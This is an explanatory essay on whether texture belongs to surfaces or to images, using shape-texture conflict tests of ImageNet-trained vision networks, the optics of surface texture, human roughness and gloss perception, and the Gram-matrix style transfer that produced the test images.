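# Is Texture a Property of Surfaces or of Images? What Shape-Texture Conflict Tests Show About Vision Networks

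## Surfaces, images and two meanings of "texture"

An image classifier is a program that labels what a digital picture shows, for example as "tabby cat" or "airliner". For most of the 2010s the most accurate classifiers were convolutional neural networks, which learn the visual patterns that go with each label from large collections of labelled photographs. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested four of these networks on pictures that combined the shape of one kind of thing with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. The networks mostly went by the texture, whereas people went by the shape. Many researchers had assumed that the networks, like people, recognise objects mainly by shape.

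How widely that result holds is still disputed. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) reports that more recent models rely more on object shape, and BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, has publicised a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference that disputes the texture bias itself. The result is often accompanied by the claim that a classifier relying on texture responds to the picture and not to the things in it. Even if the result holds for at least some networks, whether this claim follows depends on whether texture is a property of surfaces or of images, and the literature uses the word for both.

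### From the hide to the pixels

The 2018 paper includes a photograph of elephant skin with no outline of an animal. ResNet-50, a convolutional network with fifty layers, classified it as "Indian elephant" with a score of 81.4%. The next highest scores were 10.3% for indri, a large lemur, and 8.2% for black swan.

Such a picture begins with the hide, which has folds, cracks and patches of lighter and darker pigment. This fine relief and marking is the hide's surface texture. A ridge that faces the sun reflects more light towards the camera than the crack beside it, and pale pigment reflects more than dark. The light that arrives at the camera's position therefore differs in intensity from one direction to the next. In an unpublished manuscript, *Note on Structure in the Optic Array*, the psychologist James Gibson (1963) called this pattern of intensities the optic array. He insisted that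 one can describe the array without mentioning what produced it, and that treating it as information about the world is a further step. In the manuscript, an array has texture when its transitions between light and dark are abrupt enough. In dense fog they are not, and the observer gets no impression of a surface.

The lens then focuses part of this light on a sensor, and the camera records colour and brightness at each point of a grid. This step can introduce new differences. Gibson warned against confusing blur in the light itself with blur in a badly focused image of it. Dust in the air and a badly focused lens can blur the same cracks into much the same pixels, even though only the lens is part of the camera.

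Psychologists and philosophers call a property of the thing at the far end of such a chain a *distal property*, and they call the pattern that reaches the receiver the *proximal stimulus*. The depth of a crack in the hide is a distal property. The proximal stimulus is the retinal image for an eye and the array of pixel values for ResNet-50. Distal properties can be relative to the viewer. Burge and Burge, in *Shape, Perspective, and What Is and Is Not Perceived* (2022), include an object's distance from the viewer and its orientation relative to the viewer, as well as viewpoint-independent properties such as its size and shape. So the angle at which the hide slopes away from the camera is also a distal property.

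The distinction matters because surfaces and images do not match up one to one. The philosopher Jonathan Cohen observes in *Perceptual constancy* that signals at the receiver result from the things perceived and their properties, together with the angle, distance, lighting and noise. A dark pixel in the photograph may come from a crack, a patch of dark pigment or the shadow of a branch.

When a round dinner plate is tilted away from a viewer, its projection on the retina becomes an ellipse, yet the viewer still sees a round plate. When someone walks from ten metres away to two metres away from an elephant, the cracks in its hide grow about five times wider on the retina, yet the hide does not appear to change. This capacity to respond to a distal property as the same while the proximal stimulus changes is called *perceptual constancy*. Burge and Burge treat it as a mark of perceiving as opposed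 to merely sensing. On the standard view in vision science, which they defend against a recent challenge, people sense the retinal image but perceive the plate. Constancy requires more than a stable response. A program that returned "elephant" for every picture would be stable but would have no constancy for anything, because its output would also stay the same when the distal property changed.

Someone who views the elephant picture on a monitor is also looking at a flat sheet of glass, a surface with its own texture. The distal property at stake in the debate over classifiers is the texture of the photographed skin, not that of the glass. This ambiguity does not arise for the network, which receives the pixel values directly.

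ResNet-50 takes in only those values, three colour values at each of 224 by 224 positions, or 150,528 numbers. Its first layer slides small filters across the array. Each filter yields a *feature map*, a grid of numbers that measure how well the filter's pattern matches the picture at each position. Later layers apply further filters to these maps, so units deep in the network respond to combinations of patterns over a larger stretch of the picture. The final stage averages the last maps over all positions and converts the result into 1,000 scores that add up to 100%, one for each category in ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. During training, an algorithm adjusts the filters so that the score for the correct label rises. The input doesn't record how far away the elephant stood or where the sun was. No output stands for "wrinkled" or "rough" either, so researchers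 infer a network's reliance on texture from the object labels it returns.

### What the word refers to

In 1963 Gibson used "texture" for structure in light, but eight years later he used it for a property of surfaces. Gibson (1971), in *On the Distinction between Objects and Substances*, another manuscript he did not intend for publication, describes a surface as the interface between a substance and the medium in which an observer moves, such as air. Every surface has a characteristic texture and colour, and both depend on the kind of substance beneath. A surface also has a layout: its flatness or curvature, its slant, its corners and edges. Layout can change while texture stays the same. For example, crumpling a woollen blanket changes its layout, but the blanket is still recognisably wool.

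Gibson used this to separate objects from substances. A stone is an object, while the stone it is made of is a substance. An object has a surface texture, a surface colour and a persisting shape, whereas a substance such as milk has a texture and a colour but takes whatever shape circumstances give it. He noticed that nearly every picture in Brodatz's *Textures*, a book of photographs that vision researchers still use, shows a substance. The viewer can recognise fur, sand or bark but cannot tell whether there is one discrete unit of it. The elephant photograph would therefore fit well in Brodatz's book, since it shows hide and nothing that marks off one animal. ResNet-50 could not have labelled it as elephant hide, because it has an output for "Indian elephant" but none for the hide.

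Researchers who study how people tell textures apart mostly treat texture as a property of images. In their review chapter *Visual Perception of Texture*, the psychologists Landy and Graham state that "Texture is a property of an image region" and that it is defined statistically. Their example is a herd of zebras. Two overlapping zebras don't differ in colour or average brightness, and along some stretches of the border between them black meets black, so there is no local sign of an edge. Yet people see a continuous boundary, apparently because the visual system can pick up a statistical difference between the two regions, with mostly vertical stripes in one and mostly horizontal stripes in the other.

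Landy and Graham recount an early example of such a *texture statistic*, proposed by the vision researcher Béla Julesz. It is a table of how often each pair of grey levels occurs at the two ends of a rod of fixed length and orientation, placed at every possible position in the image. The table describes the region without recording where any particular element lies. Julesz suggested that whether people can tell two textures apart at a glance depends mainly on differences between their tables. He and others later found counterexamples, so the tables don't fully account for what people see, but they still illustrate this kind of statistic well.

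Machine-vision work turns this into a definition. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as an image, or a region of one, with *spatially stationary* statistics, meaning roughly that the statistics come out the same wherever in the region one computes them. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) gives the exact form. Let $Y$ be a random field, a process that assigns a random brightness to every point of an endless pixel grid, and let $g$ be any shift of the grid by whole numbers of pixels. The field is stationary if

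$$g.Y \stackrel{d}{=} Y \quad \text{for every } g \in \mathbb{Z}^2,$$

where the sign in the middle means "has the same probability distribution as". A texture image is then a finite window on one outcome of such a process. Strictly, stationarity belongs to the process, and no finite photograph can have it. To call a particular photograph a texture is to model it as a sample from a stationary process, and one can only estimate the statistics of that process from the pixels at hand.

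Computer graphics uses "texture" in a way that combines the two meanings. *Graph entropies in texture segmentation of images* (2015) explains that a texture in this field is a map of intensities that a program lays over the surface of an object described geometrically. The texture is thus an image that serves as the surface's markings.

Authors switch between these senses without saying so. Landy and Graham assign texture to image regions, then a few sentences later write of two abutting image regions with different "surface texture". Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, likewise name "surface texture" as a cue that networks rely on more than people do. The switch causes no confusion with a photograph like the one of elephant hide, where a textured surface fills the frame and the picture has fairly even statistics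 throughout, but in other pictures the two senses refer to different things.

### A gravel floor and a crowd of bottles

A floor evenly covered in gravel has the same surface texture everywhere, with the same stones, sizes and spacing. In a photograph taken from standing height, with the floor receding from the camera, a pebble eight metres away is only a quarter as wide as an equal pebble at two metres. If the near pebbles are 40 pixels wide and the far ones 10, Julesz's rod can be placed horizontally on the image with a length of 10 pixels. Near the bottom, both ends of the rod usually fall on the same stone and the grey levels agree, but near the top they almost always fall on different stones. Because the statistics change from bottom to top, the picture as a whole is not one texture by the stationary definition, although it shows one uniformly textured surface. In Gibson's terms, the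 floor's slant belongs to its layout, so it changes the image but not the surface's texture.

*Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) offers a way around this problem by defining a texture as an image region that one can *rectify*, meaning turn into a sample of a locally stationary process by an invertible transformation. For the gravel, the transformation would be a progressive stretch that undoes the perspective. The floor then fits the definition, but this doesn't suit anyone who wants texture to be purely a matter of the image, because the stretch needed at each point depends on how the floor lies relative to the camera. The uneven statistics that keep the floor from being a single image texture are also a cue to its slant. Landy and Graham note that continuous change in texture can produce a perception of three-dimensional shape, an idea they trace to Gibson's earlier work.

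The opposite mismatch occurs in the texture pictures that Geirhos and colleagues used. For animals, these were typically full-width patches of skin or fur. Manufactured things seldom have a distinctive surface texture, so their pictures typically showed many copies of the object, such as bottles, next to each other. A single bottle has a neck, a body and a base in fixed places, so its image statistics differ from part to part. With enough bottles in the frame, the statistics even out and the picture counts as a texture. But the picture shows many smooth surfaces rather than one textured surface, and some may be in front of others, an arrangement Gibson thought Brodatz's photographs lacked.

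Gibson would have granted that the line between objects and texture is not sharp. Stones and pebbles of every size lie between rocks on a beach and grains of sand, and a heap of bottles seen from far enough away might count as a kind of coarse gravel. But this gives little reason to call a picture texture when each bottle in it is plainly visible. The bottle picture is not unusual in the test. Eleven of the sixteen categories are manufactured things, from airplanes to ovens, and at three texture pictures per category they account for 33 of the 48.

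### The dispute

The criticism that networks register only the proximal stimulus comes mainly from vision psychologists. *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) draws on a view of human sight in which the retinal image matters only as evidence about the object that caused it. Recovering the object is an ill-posed problem because different objects can produce the same image. The visual system therefore needs heuristics, and the human preference for shape reflects them. Bowers and colleagues doubt that networks learn these heuristics from being trained to label pictures, and they count the networks' use of texture as one sign that they have not.

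Texture is only part of their case. Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues (2023), in *Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property of Learning to Classify*, reach a similar conclusion from how people and networks respond to changes in the relations between an object's parts. People's behaviour depended mainly on how many relations had changed, while the networks were equally sensitive to all types of deformation. An answer about texture alone does not affect that result.

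If texture is what Gibson described in 1971, a lasting feature of a surface that depends on its substance, then a classifier that relies on texture is relying on a fact about the elephant, whose wrinkled hide is as much a part of it as its legs. On this view, the networks differ from people in which distal property they favour, and their preference for texture does not show that they fail to detect properties of objects. Gibson's manuscript gives this view some further support, because it classes an object's silhouette among the things that change as the observer moves and its surface texture among the things that do not. "Shape" also has two senses, since a dinner plate's roundness is distal and the ellipse on the retina is proximal.

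Geirhos and colleagues instead defined a texture, for their experiment, as an image region with stationary statistics. If their networks relied on texture in this sense, they responded to a pattern in the pixels. Elephant hide commonly produces such a pattern in photographs, but other things can produce it too, and the same hide can fail to produce it in a different light or at a different slant. People who hold either view of texture can accept the 81.4% score for "Indian elephant". They disagree over whether the network was responding to wrinkled hide or to an arrangement of light and dark that usually comes with it.

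## How a surface's texture becomes a pattern in an image

The more closely the pattern of light and dark in an image is correlated with the texture of an elephant's hide, the more we can learn about the hide from the image. That correlation depends partly on optics. For simple surfaces, we can calculate how much the pattern changes when the camera moves back, the surface slopes away, or the light moves.

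### Distance and slant

Suppose a sheet of leather has regular pebbling, with one bump every $P$ millimetres. In a photograph the bumps repeat every $p$ pixels. For a small patch of leather at distance $Z$ from the camera,

$$p = \frac{fP}{Z}\cos\sigma.$$

Here $f$ is the focal length, roughly the distance from the lens to the sensor, measured in pixel widths. The slant $\sigma$ is the angle by which the patch is turned away from facing the camera. The cosine applies only along the direction in which the leather recedes. Perpendicular to that direction, the image period is $fP/Z$.

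In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, leather bumps spaced 5 mm apart and facing the camera repeat every 10 pixels at 0.5 m and every 2.5 pixels at 2 m. Bumps spaced 20 mm apart also repeat every 10 pixels at 2 m. If the coarse bumps are enlarged copies of the fine ones and the light is the same, the patches of pixels match, and a viewer can't tell from them which leather the camera faced. Slant creates a similar ambiguity. If the fine leather at 0.5 m turns by 60 degrees, its bumps still repeat every 10 pixels in one direction but every 5 pixels in the other, and round bumps become ellipses. Leather with oval bumps, spaced 5 mm apart one way and 2.5 mm the other, produces the same ellipses when it faces the camera at the same distance.

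The pixel grid also sets a limit, because it cannot represent a pattern that repeats more often than once every two pixels. For this camera, the 5 mm pebbling is lost beyond 2.5 m, where it blurs into an even tone or produces a false, coarser pattern. Shrinking the picture has the same effect. ResNet-50 takes images 224 pixels wide, so a photograph 1,000 pixels wide may have to be shrunk by a factor of about 4.5. This reduces a period of 10 pixels to 2.2, and the pebbling then survives only if the leather was within about 56 cm of the camera.

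### Where the light comes from

Bumps also differ from printed marks in how they respond to light. A perfectly matt surface looks equally bright from every viewing direction, and its brightness is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the incoming light and the surface's perpendicular. Suppose a matt sheet consists of long, low ridges whose sides tilt alternately 10 degrees to the left and right. Light from straight overhead strikes every side at 10 degrees from its perpendicular, so all the sides are equally bright and the ridges disappear from the image.

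Now move the lamp 60 degrees to the left. The light strikes the left-facing facets at 50 degrees, with a cosine of 0.64, and the right-facing facets at 70 degrees, with a cosine of 0.34. A common measure of contrast is the difference between the two brightnesses divided by their sum, which here comes to about 0.31. For a lamp at angle $\theta$ from overhead and facets tilted by $\alpha$, this contrast is

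$$C = \tan\theta\,\tan\alpha,$$

as long as the light still reaches both sides. Moving the lamp from 30 to 60 degrees therefore triples the contrast, from 0.10 to 0.31, although the sheet has not changed. Past 80 degrees the far sides of the ridges fall into shadow.

Light from the whole sky reduces the contrast between the two kinds of facet because it reaches both almost equally. If it adds as much brightness as the lamp gives the two facets on average, the contrast at 60 degrees falls by half, to about 0.15.

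The formula also shows why contrast alone doesn't determine the relief. Facets tilted 28 degrees under a lamp at 30 degrees also have a contrast of 0.31. So does a flat card with printed stripes that reflect 47% and 25% of the light, and the card keeps that contrast wherever the lamp stands. An observer could tell the card from the ridges by moving the lamp overhead and seeing whether the stripes vanish, but not from a single photograph.

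So the same surface can produce many image patterns, and different surfaces can produce the same one. Still, with the lamp and camera fixed, steeper ridges always give more contrast and coarser pebbling a longer period. An image pattern can therefore be good evidence about a surface when distance, slant and lighting vary little, but it is poor evidence when they vary widely.

### Seeing hills and hollows

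One common proposal is that the visual system copes with this ambiguity by making assumptions about the surface. Todd, Oomes and colleagues point out in *The Perception of Doubly Curved Surfaces From Anisotropic Textures* that existing models for working out three-dimensional shape from texture all assume some regularity in the surface's markings. Some models assume the markings are isotropic, meaning they have no preferred direction, and so treat ellipses in the image as a sign of slant. Others assume only that the markings are homogeneous, meaning their statistics are the same all over the surface, and so attribute any change across the image to a change in distance or slant.

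To test whether people depend on isotropy, Todd and colleagues rendered four smooth, randomly shaped solids as if carved from patterned material. The patterns included round dots, dots stretched to twice their length, and stripes. Five observers, three of them authors of the study, looked with one eye and marked the near and far points along lines across each solid. An observer who assumed isotropy would have misplaced these points on the solids with stretched dots. Instead, the observers' marks agreed almost perfectly with the real positions ($r^2 = 0.985$), with no detectable difference between the isotropic and anisotropic textures.

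The same observers could tell where the hills and hollows were, but they did much worse when they had to reproduce the depth of the relief. They set it at between 25% and 62% of its true depth, depending on the person. People's ability to locate hills and hollows also has limits. Todd and Thaler, in *The perception of 3D shape from texture based on directional width gradients*, predicted how a surface's apparent shape would be distorted if people assume its markings are homogeneous when they are in fact uneven. In two experiments, observers' judgements of which parts were nearer or farther were consistent with these predictions.

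### Roughness under a moving lamp

Those experiments used texture as a clue to shape. For the dispute over classifiers, it matters more whether people see the texture itself as constant. Roughness is one of the texture properties that researchers have studied most directly. In *How direction of illumination affects visually perceived surface roughness*, Ho, Landy and Maloney (2006) rendered bumpy sheets 19 cm across. To make each sheet, the program took a flat grid of 20 by 20 points, moved every point backwards or forwards by a random amount, and joined neighbouring points into triangles. The range of these movements set the sheet's roughness at one of eight levels. A lamp to the observer's left shone at 50, 60 or 70 degrees to the surface, so a smaller angle meant more glancing light. On the shallow ridges described above, going from 70 to 50 degrees would multiply the contrast by about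 2.3.

Observers looked through a stereoscope, which shows each eye its own picture, so they could judge depth from binocular disparity (the difference between the two eyes' views) as well as from shading. On each trial they saw two sheets in succession, under lamps at different angles, and chose the rougher. The experimenters adjusted one sheet's relief from trial to trial to estimate the level at which observers would choose it half the time, and took the two sheets to look equally rough at that level. For someone with perfect roughness constancy, sheets that looked equally rough would have equal relief, so a graph of one sheet's relief against the other's would be a line with slope 1.

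For seven observers and three pairs of lamp positions, nearly all the slopes were below 1, meaning that the same sheet looked rougher under more glancing light. A slope of 0.5, for example, would mean that a sheet under the lower lamp needed only half the relief to match one under the higher lamp. Ho, Maloney and Landy (2006) repeated the test with new observers, who showed the same bias.

In some trials, the experimenters added matt and glossy objects whose shadows and highlights gave observers clues to the lamp's position. This made almost no difference, according to *Cues and Pseudocues in Texture and Shape Perception*, a chapter by Landy, Ho and colleagues that reviews this work. A later experiment kept the lamp still and moved the viewpoint. For most of its four observers, a sheet looked rougher from viewpoints where more of its shadows were visible.

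Landy and colleagues explain these errors with the idea of a *pseudocue*, an image measure that varies with a surface property but also with irrelevant conditions. For example, the proportion of a sheet in shadow increases when the bumps get deeper, but also when the lamp moves lower. Someone who judges roughness by shadow without allowing for the lamp will correctly see a sheet with deeper bumps as rougher, but will also think the sheet is rougher when only the lamp has been lowered.

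To test this explanation, they modelled perceived roughness $R$ as a weighted sum:

$$R = w_dR_d + w_pR_p + w_mR_m + w_sR_s + w_cR_c.$$

$R_d$ is the sheet's actual relief, which disparity and other reliable cues presumably convey. The other four terms are candidate pseudocues: the proportion of the image in shadow, the average brightness outside the shadows, the variation in that brightness, and another measure of contrast. When two sheets look equally rough, $R$ is the same for both. Any difference in their actual relief must then offset the differences in the four pseudocues, so one can estimate the relative weights from the observers' matches. A combination of the pseudocues accounted for 33% to 82% of the variance in these matches, depending on the observer.

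This is fairly strong evidence that image measures influence what people see, but it does not show which of them the visual system uses, since shadow, darkness and contrast tend to change together when a lamp moves. It also does not show that people respond to the image alone, because the observers judged deeper relief as rougher under the same lamp and had disparity as a cue.

Weights like these can change with experience. In another experiment that Landy and colleagues describe, twelve people judged the depth of a single smooth bump that cast a shadow. Before training, the size of the shadow biased six of them. Then all twelve felt the bump through a device that pushed back against a fingertip, programmed so that the felt depth followed the size of the shadow instead of the bump's true depth. When they judged by sight alone again, five of the twelve showed a significantly larger bias. The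 sample is small and most participants didn't shift, but the result shows that some people rely more on an image measure after it has agreed with a source they trust.

### Gloss and the brightness histogram

Psychologists have argued for longer about gloss, partly because it has become a test case for two kinds of theory, which Keshvari and Wijntjes (2024) describe in *Peripheral material perception*. Inverse-optics theories hold that the visual system in effect works back through the physics, combining the image with assumptions about light and surfaces to estimate a material's properties. Statistical theories hold that it relies on regularities in the retinal image that usually accompany a given material property.

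In 2007 Isamu Motoyoshi and three colleagues made a bold statistical proposal. A dark, shiny surface produces an image that is mostly dark, with a few very bright highlights. A histogram of its brightness, which counts how many pixels have each value, therefore has a long tail on the bright side. Statisticians measure this lopsidedness as *skewness*:

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{\sum (I-m)^3}{N\,s^3},$$

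where $I$ is the brightness of a pixel, $m$ the average, $s$ the standard deviation and $N$ the number of pixels. If 95 pixels have a brightness of 10 and five have a brightness of 110, the skewness is about 4.1. With 95 bright pixels and five dark ones it is −4.1. Shuffling the pixels leaves the skewness unchanged, so it is a very simple texture statistic.

Motoyoshi and colleagues made 24 stucco-like samples, with six shades of grey and four levels of gloss, photographed them and asked people to rate how light and how glossy they looked. Photographs with more positive skewness generally looked darker and glossier. Altering a photograph's histogram to make it more positively skewed also led people to rate the surface as darker and glossier. Across 42 pictures of other materials, such as food, plastic plates and string, skewness had a correlation of −0.80 with perceived lightness and 0.61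 with perceived gloss. After people had looked for a while at patterns with strong positive skewness, the next material looked lighter and less glossy, an aftereffect that MIT News (2007) compares to the after-image that follows staring at a colour. Motoyoshi and colleagues took this aftereffect as a sign that the early visual system computes something like skewness.

They did not claim that skewness is sufficient, and one of their control experiments shows why. They scrambled the spatial structure of the stucco pictures while keeping the overall amount of coarse and fine detail, then gave the scrambled versions skewed histograms. People's lightness ratings hardly changed, but their gloss ratings fell sharply. Observers reported that the bright spots looked like dust or snowflakes, so a bright spot evidently also has to be in the right place to look like a highlight.

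Kim and Anderson (2010), in *Image statistics and the perception of surface gloss and lightness*, tested the aftereffect. Perceived gloss declined after people looked at skewed patterns, but lightness did not change consistently. Patterns with zero skewness also reduced perceived gloss about as much as positively skewed ones. If so, the aftereffect gives little reason to think that the visual system contains skewness detectors. They also produced images of glossy surfaces in which the histogram was negatively skewed. More recently, Kiyokawa, Yoshida and Kuriki (2024) reported in a conference poster, *Skewness adaptation induced an asymmetric effect in glossiness perception*, that looking at skewed patterns does affect perceived gloss, though unevenly, and does not affect how translucent a material looks. Even so, skewness no longer looks like a general explanation of perceived gloss.

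Apparent gloss seems to depend instead on whether highlights line up with the surface's curvature and shading. Todd and Norman (2018) cite a series of studies that found this, several of them by Kim, Anderson and Phillip Marlow. The visual system needs some estimate of the curvature to tell whether a highlight lines up with it, and a histogram doesn't contain one. This favours the inverse-optics side.

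Yet people see a surface's gloss differently under different lighting, which they would not do if the visual system really recovered the surface's physical properties from the image. Zhang, de Ridder and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of light map orientation and shape on the visual perception*, list many studies in which glossy surfaces look rather matt under diffuse light and glossier under directed light. They also cite Maria Olkkonen and David Brainard's 2010 experiments as an example of gloss that appears to differ between lighting environments. Wendt and Faul (2017), in *Increasing the Complexity of the Illumination May Reduce Gloss Constancy*, lit a computer-generated object with three small lamps and varied the lamps' positions. Small changes sometimes altered the perceived gloss dramatically. When neighbouring highlights overlapped so much that they merged into one, people consistently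 underestimated the object's gloss.

Some of these failures may come from the pictures rather than the viewers. Real shiny surfaces reflect more light at glancing angles (the Fresnel effect), and some rendering methods simulate this incorrectly. *Perceived roughness of glossy objects*, a 2021 study, compared a simpler rendering method with one that simulates Fresnel effects correctly. Objects rendered with the simpler method looked significantly less glossy in outdoor light than in indoor light, but there was no systematic difference with the other method.

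Fleming, Dror and Adelson (2003) take a middle position between the two kinds of theory. In *Real-world Illumination and the Perception of Surface Reflectance Properties*, they suggest that people have tacit knowledge of typical real-world lighting. People could then reject unlikely interpretations of an image and estimate how a surface reflects light without knowing the exact illumination. That would explain why constancy is often good in everyday scenes and why it might fail under lighting such as three small lamps in the dark.

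### One set of pixels, two things seen

Two image regions with the same statistics can look like different materials. Marlow, Anderson and their colleagues showed people a striped pattern inside different outlines. The pattern's internal statistics stayed the same, but it could look matt or metallic depending on the outline. Ritchie and van Buren, in *When scenes look like materials*, cite this result to support a broader argument based on paintings by René Magritte.

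*The Happy Donor* (1966) shows the silhouette of a man in a bowler hat, filled with an evening landscape of a house, trees and a moon. A viewer can see the silhouette as a solid figure with the landscape painted on it or draped over it, and then the landscape looks fairly flat, like a material. The viewer can also see the silhouette as a window, and then the countryside seems to extend behind the canvas in all directions. The appearance can switch between the two without any change to the canvas. Ritchie and van Buren conclude that image statistics, whether of the region or of the whole picture, cannot determine whether people see a material or a scene. The visual system also has to decide which regions are figures and which are background.

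Ritchie and van Buren grant that statistics may be enough for narrower tasks, such as telling a glossy material from a matt one or a beach from a forest. They also observe that looking at the place where the silhouette meets the wall encourages viewers to see a figure, while looking at the house encourages them to see a window. Someone who favours statistics could argue from this that attention might change which of the painting's statistics the visual system uses, even though the statistics themselves are fixed. But to select the statistics of one region, the visual system must already have some way of marking off that region, and this is much of what Ritchie and van Buren are arguing for.

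Keshvari and Wijntjes tested a much larger set of statistics than skewness alone, developed by Javier Portilla and Eero Simoncelli, which covers patterns at several sizes and orientations. They converted 300 close-up photographs of stone, water, wood, fabric, foliage and leather to grey and generated a synthetic version of each that had the same statistics but was otherwise random. Five people sorted the original photographs into the six categories and eleven sorted the synthetic versions, all with unlimited viewing time. People did far worse with the synthetic versions, so even this large set of statistics leaves out much of what they use when they look straight at a material.

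When people saw the original photographs in their peripheral vision, by contrast, their performance was closer to what the synthetic textures predicted. Keshvari and Wijntjes connect this with the hypothesis that peripheral vision represents the world in a statistical, texture-like way. If that is right, how much people rely on structure rather than statistics may depend on where in the visual field a surface appears.

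But an observer can rely on image measures and still be estimating a surface property. Landy and colleagues regard the difference between a cue and a pseudocue as one of degree. Binocular disparity is an accepted cue to depth, yet raw disparity is also misleading, because the same disparity corresponds to different depths at different viewing distances. It becomes a good guide to depth once the visual system allows for the distance. Shadow could become a good guide to roughness in the same way if the visual system allowed for the position of the lamp. On this view, the observers in the roughness experiments were estimating the relief of the sheets but correcting too little for the light.

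## What shape-texture conflict images contain and what they measure

For the 2018 experiment, a program computed each conflict image, such as a cat with an elephant's hide, from two photographs, one of an object and one of a texture. The program took a set of statistics from the texture photograph, so what "texture" means in the results depends on those statistics. *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) had introduced these statistics for a different purpose, generating new samples of a texture from a single picture.

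### The Gram matrix

The statistics come from the feature maps of a trained network. Gatys and colleagues used VGG-19, a convolutional network that other researchers had trained to label ImageNet photographs. Take one of its layers, and let $F_{ik}$ be the value of feature map $i$ at position $k$. The layer's *Gram matrix* is a table with one entry for each pair of maps:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}.$$

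Each entry is the product of the two maps' values at the same position, averaged over all positions. It is large if the two maps tend to be strongly active in the same places.

Suppose a layer has only two filters, one for thin vertical lines and one for dark spots, and the picture is so small that each map has four positions. The line filter's values are 2, 0, 1, 0 and the spot filter's values are 1, 0, 3, 0. The entry for lines with lines is 2² + 1² = 5, the entry for spots with spots is 1² + 3² = 10, and the entry for lines with spots is 2×1 + 1×3 = 5:

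$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 5 \\ 5 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the positions are reordered as 3, 1, 4, 2, the line values become 1, 2, 0, 0 and the spot values become 3, 1, 0, 0. The matrix does not change, because each sum contains the same products in a different order, and this holds for any reordering. The matrix does change if the lines and spots no longer coincide. With the original line values of 2, 0, 1, 0 and spot values of 0, 1, 0, 3, the diagonal entries are still 5 and 10, but the entry for lines with spots falls to 0. The matrix therefore shows whether lines and spots occur together, but not where.

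Each value in a feature map depends on the layout of pixels within a patch of the picture, so rearranging the map's positions is not the same as rearranging pixels. The patches are 3 pixels wide in VGG-19's first layer and grow from layer to layer. Gram matrices from the deeper layers therefore preserve the arrangement within fairly large pieces of a picture, but not how the pieces fit together.

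To generate a texture, the program starts with random pixels, runs them through VGG-19 and compares the resulting Gram matrices with those of the source picture. It then changes every pixel slightly to reduce the mismatch, and repeats this many times. When Gatys and colleagues matched only the lowest layer, the result was little more than noise. When they matched many layers, natural textures came out almost indistinguishable from the originals, although very regular structures such as brick walls sometimes failed. Given an ordinary photograph, the program preserved small pieces of the scene but scrambled their arrangement.

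The full set of matrices contains about 852,000 numbers, over five times as many as the 150,528 values ResNet-50 takes in, though a reduced set of about 10,000 worked nearly as well. The matrices also keep some information about position. One source picture had a yellow box near its bottom left corner, and the box reappeared near that corner in the generated textures. Gatys and colleagues found that some of VGG-19's feature maps are active only along the picture's border, which indicates roughly where things are.

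Two pictures with matching Gram matrices often look like the same texture to people, but the matrices don't sort textures as people do. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) used 5,640 photographs that people had assigned to 47 categories, such as "striped", "bumpy" and "woven". For each of 13 networks, a program grouped the photographs into 47 clusters by the similarity of their Gram matrices. If the clusters had matched the human categories perfectly, knowing a photograph's cluster would have given $\log_2 47$, or about 5.5 bits, of information about its category. The best result was about 2.7 bits. A program that learned from the human labels might get more out of the matrices, but the result suggests that similarity between Gram matrices is only a rough guide to whether people would call two surfaces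 bumpy.

### Imposing one picture's statistics on another

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, turned the same procedure into *style transfer*, which redraws a photograph in the manner of a painting. The program again starts with random pixels and adjusts them, but now it minimises a sum of two mismatches:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,k}(F_{ik}-P_{ik})^2 \;+\; \beta\sum_l \frac{w_l}{4N_l^2M_l^2}\sum_{i,j}(G^l_{ij}-A^l_{ij})^2.$$

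The $\alpha$ term compares the content of the new picture and the photograph, using their feature maps $F$ and $P$, position by position, in one fairly deep layer of VGG-19. The $\beta$ term compares the style of the new picture and the painting, using their Gram matrices $G^l$ and $A^l$ in five layers, each with a weight $w_l$ of one fifth. Layer $l$ has $N_l$ feature maps with $M_l$ positions each. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each mismatch counts.

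Geirhos and colleagues used this method with a photograph of a texture in place of the painting. For the cat with elephant hide, the content term pushes the image towards having the cat photograph's features in the same places. The style term pushes it towards having the same frequency of feature combinations, over the whole image, as the photograph of hide. Gatys and colleagues point out that usually no image satisfies both. The result is a compromise, and how recognisable the cat and the hide remain varies between pairs of photographs.

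The style term can also carry over more than fine detail. Given the sizes of VGG-19's filters, a unit in the deepest of the five style layers responds to a patch up to 156 pixels wide, and the conflict images are 224 pixels wide. Some of the statistics the program matches can therefore reflect the layout of something that fills more than half the width of the texture photograph.

### The experiment and its results

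Geirhos and colleagues first tested networks on black silhouettes and on line drawings made by an edge detector. The networks did much worse than people, but these pictures are very unlike the photographs used in training, so the networks might have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar rather than because the pictures lacked texture. Style transfer keeps the statistics of the images closer to those of photographs.

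To make the conflict images, the researchers collected 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories, and 48 texture photographs, three for each category. They kept only photographs that all four of their networks labelled correctly. These sources allow 7,680 pairings, but the researchers made 1,280 images, five for each combination of a shape category and a texture category. The analysis left out the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category, because they contained no conflict.

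Ten people saw the 1,280 images. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of visual noise, and the viewer then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 category icons. The instructions favoured neither cue. The networks received the same images, and the researchers converted their 1,000 ImageNet labels into the 16 categories. The result for each is its *shape bias*,

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t},$$

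where $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape category and $n_t$ the number that match the texture category. For people it was 95.9%. For ResNet-50 it was 22.1%, for VGG-16 (a slightly smaller relative of VGG-19) 17.2%, for GoogLeNet 31.2%, and for AlexNet, the oldest of the four, 42.9%.

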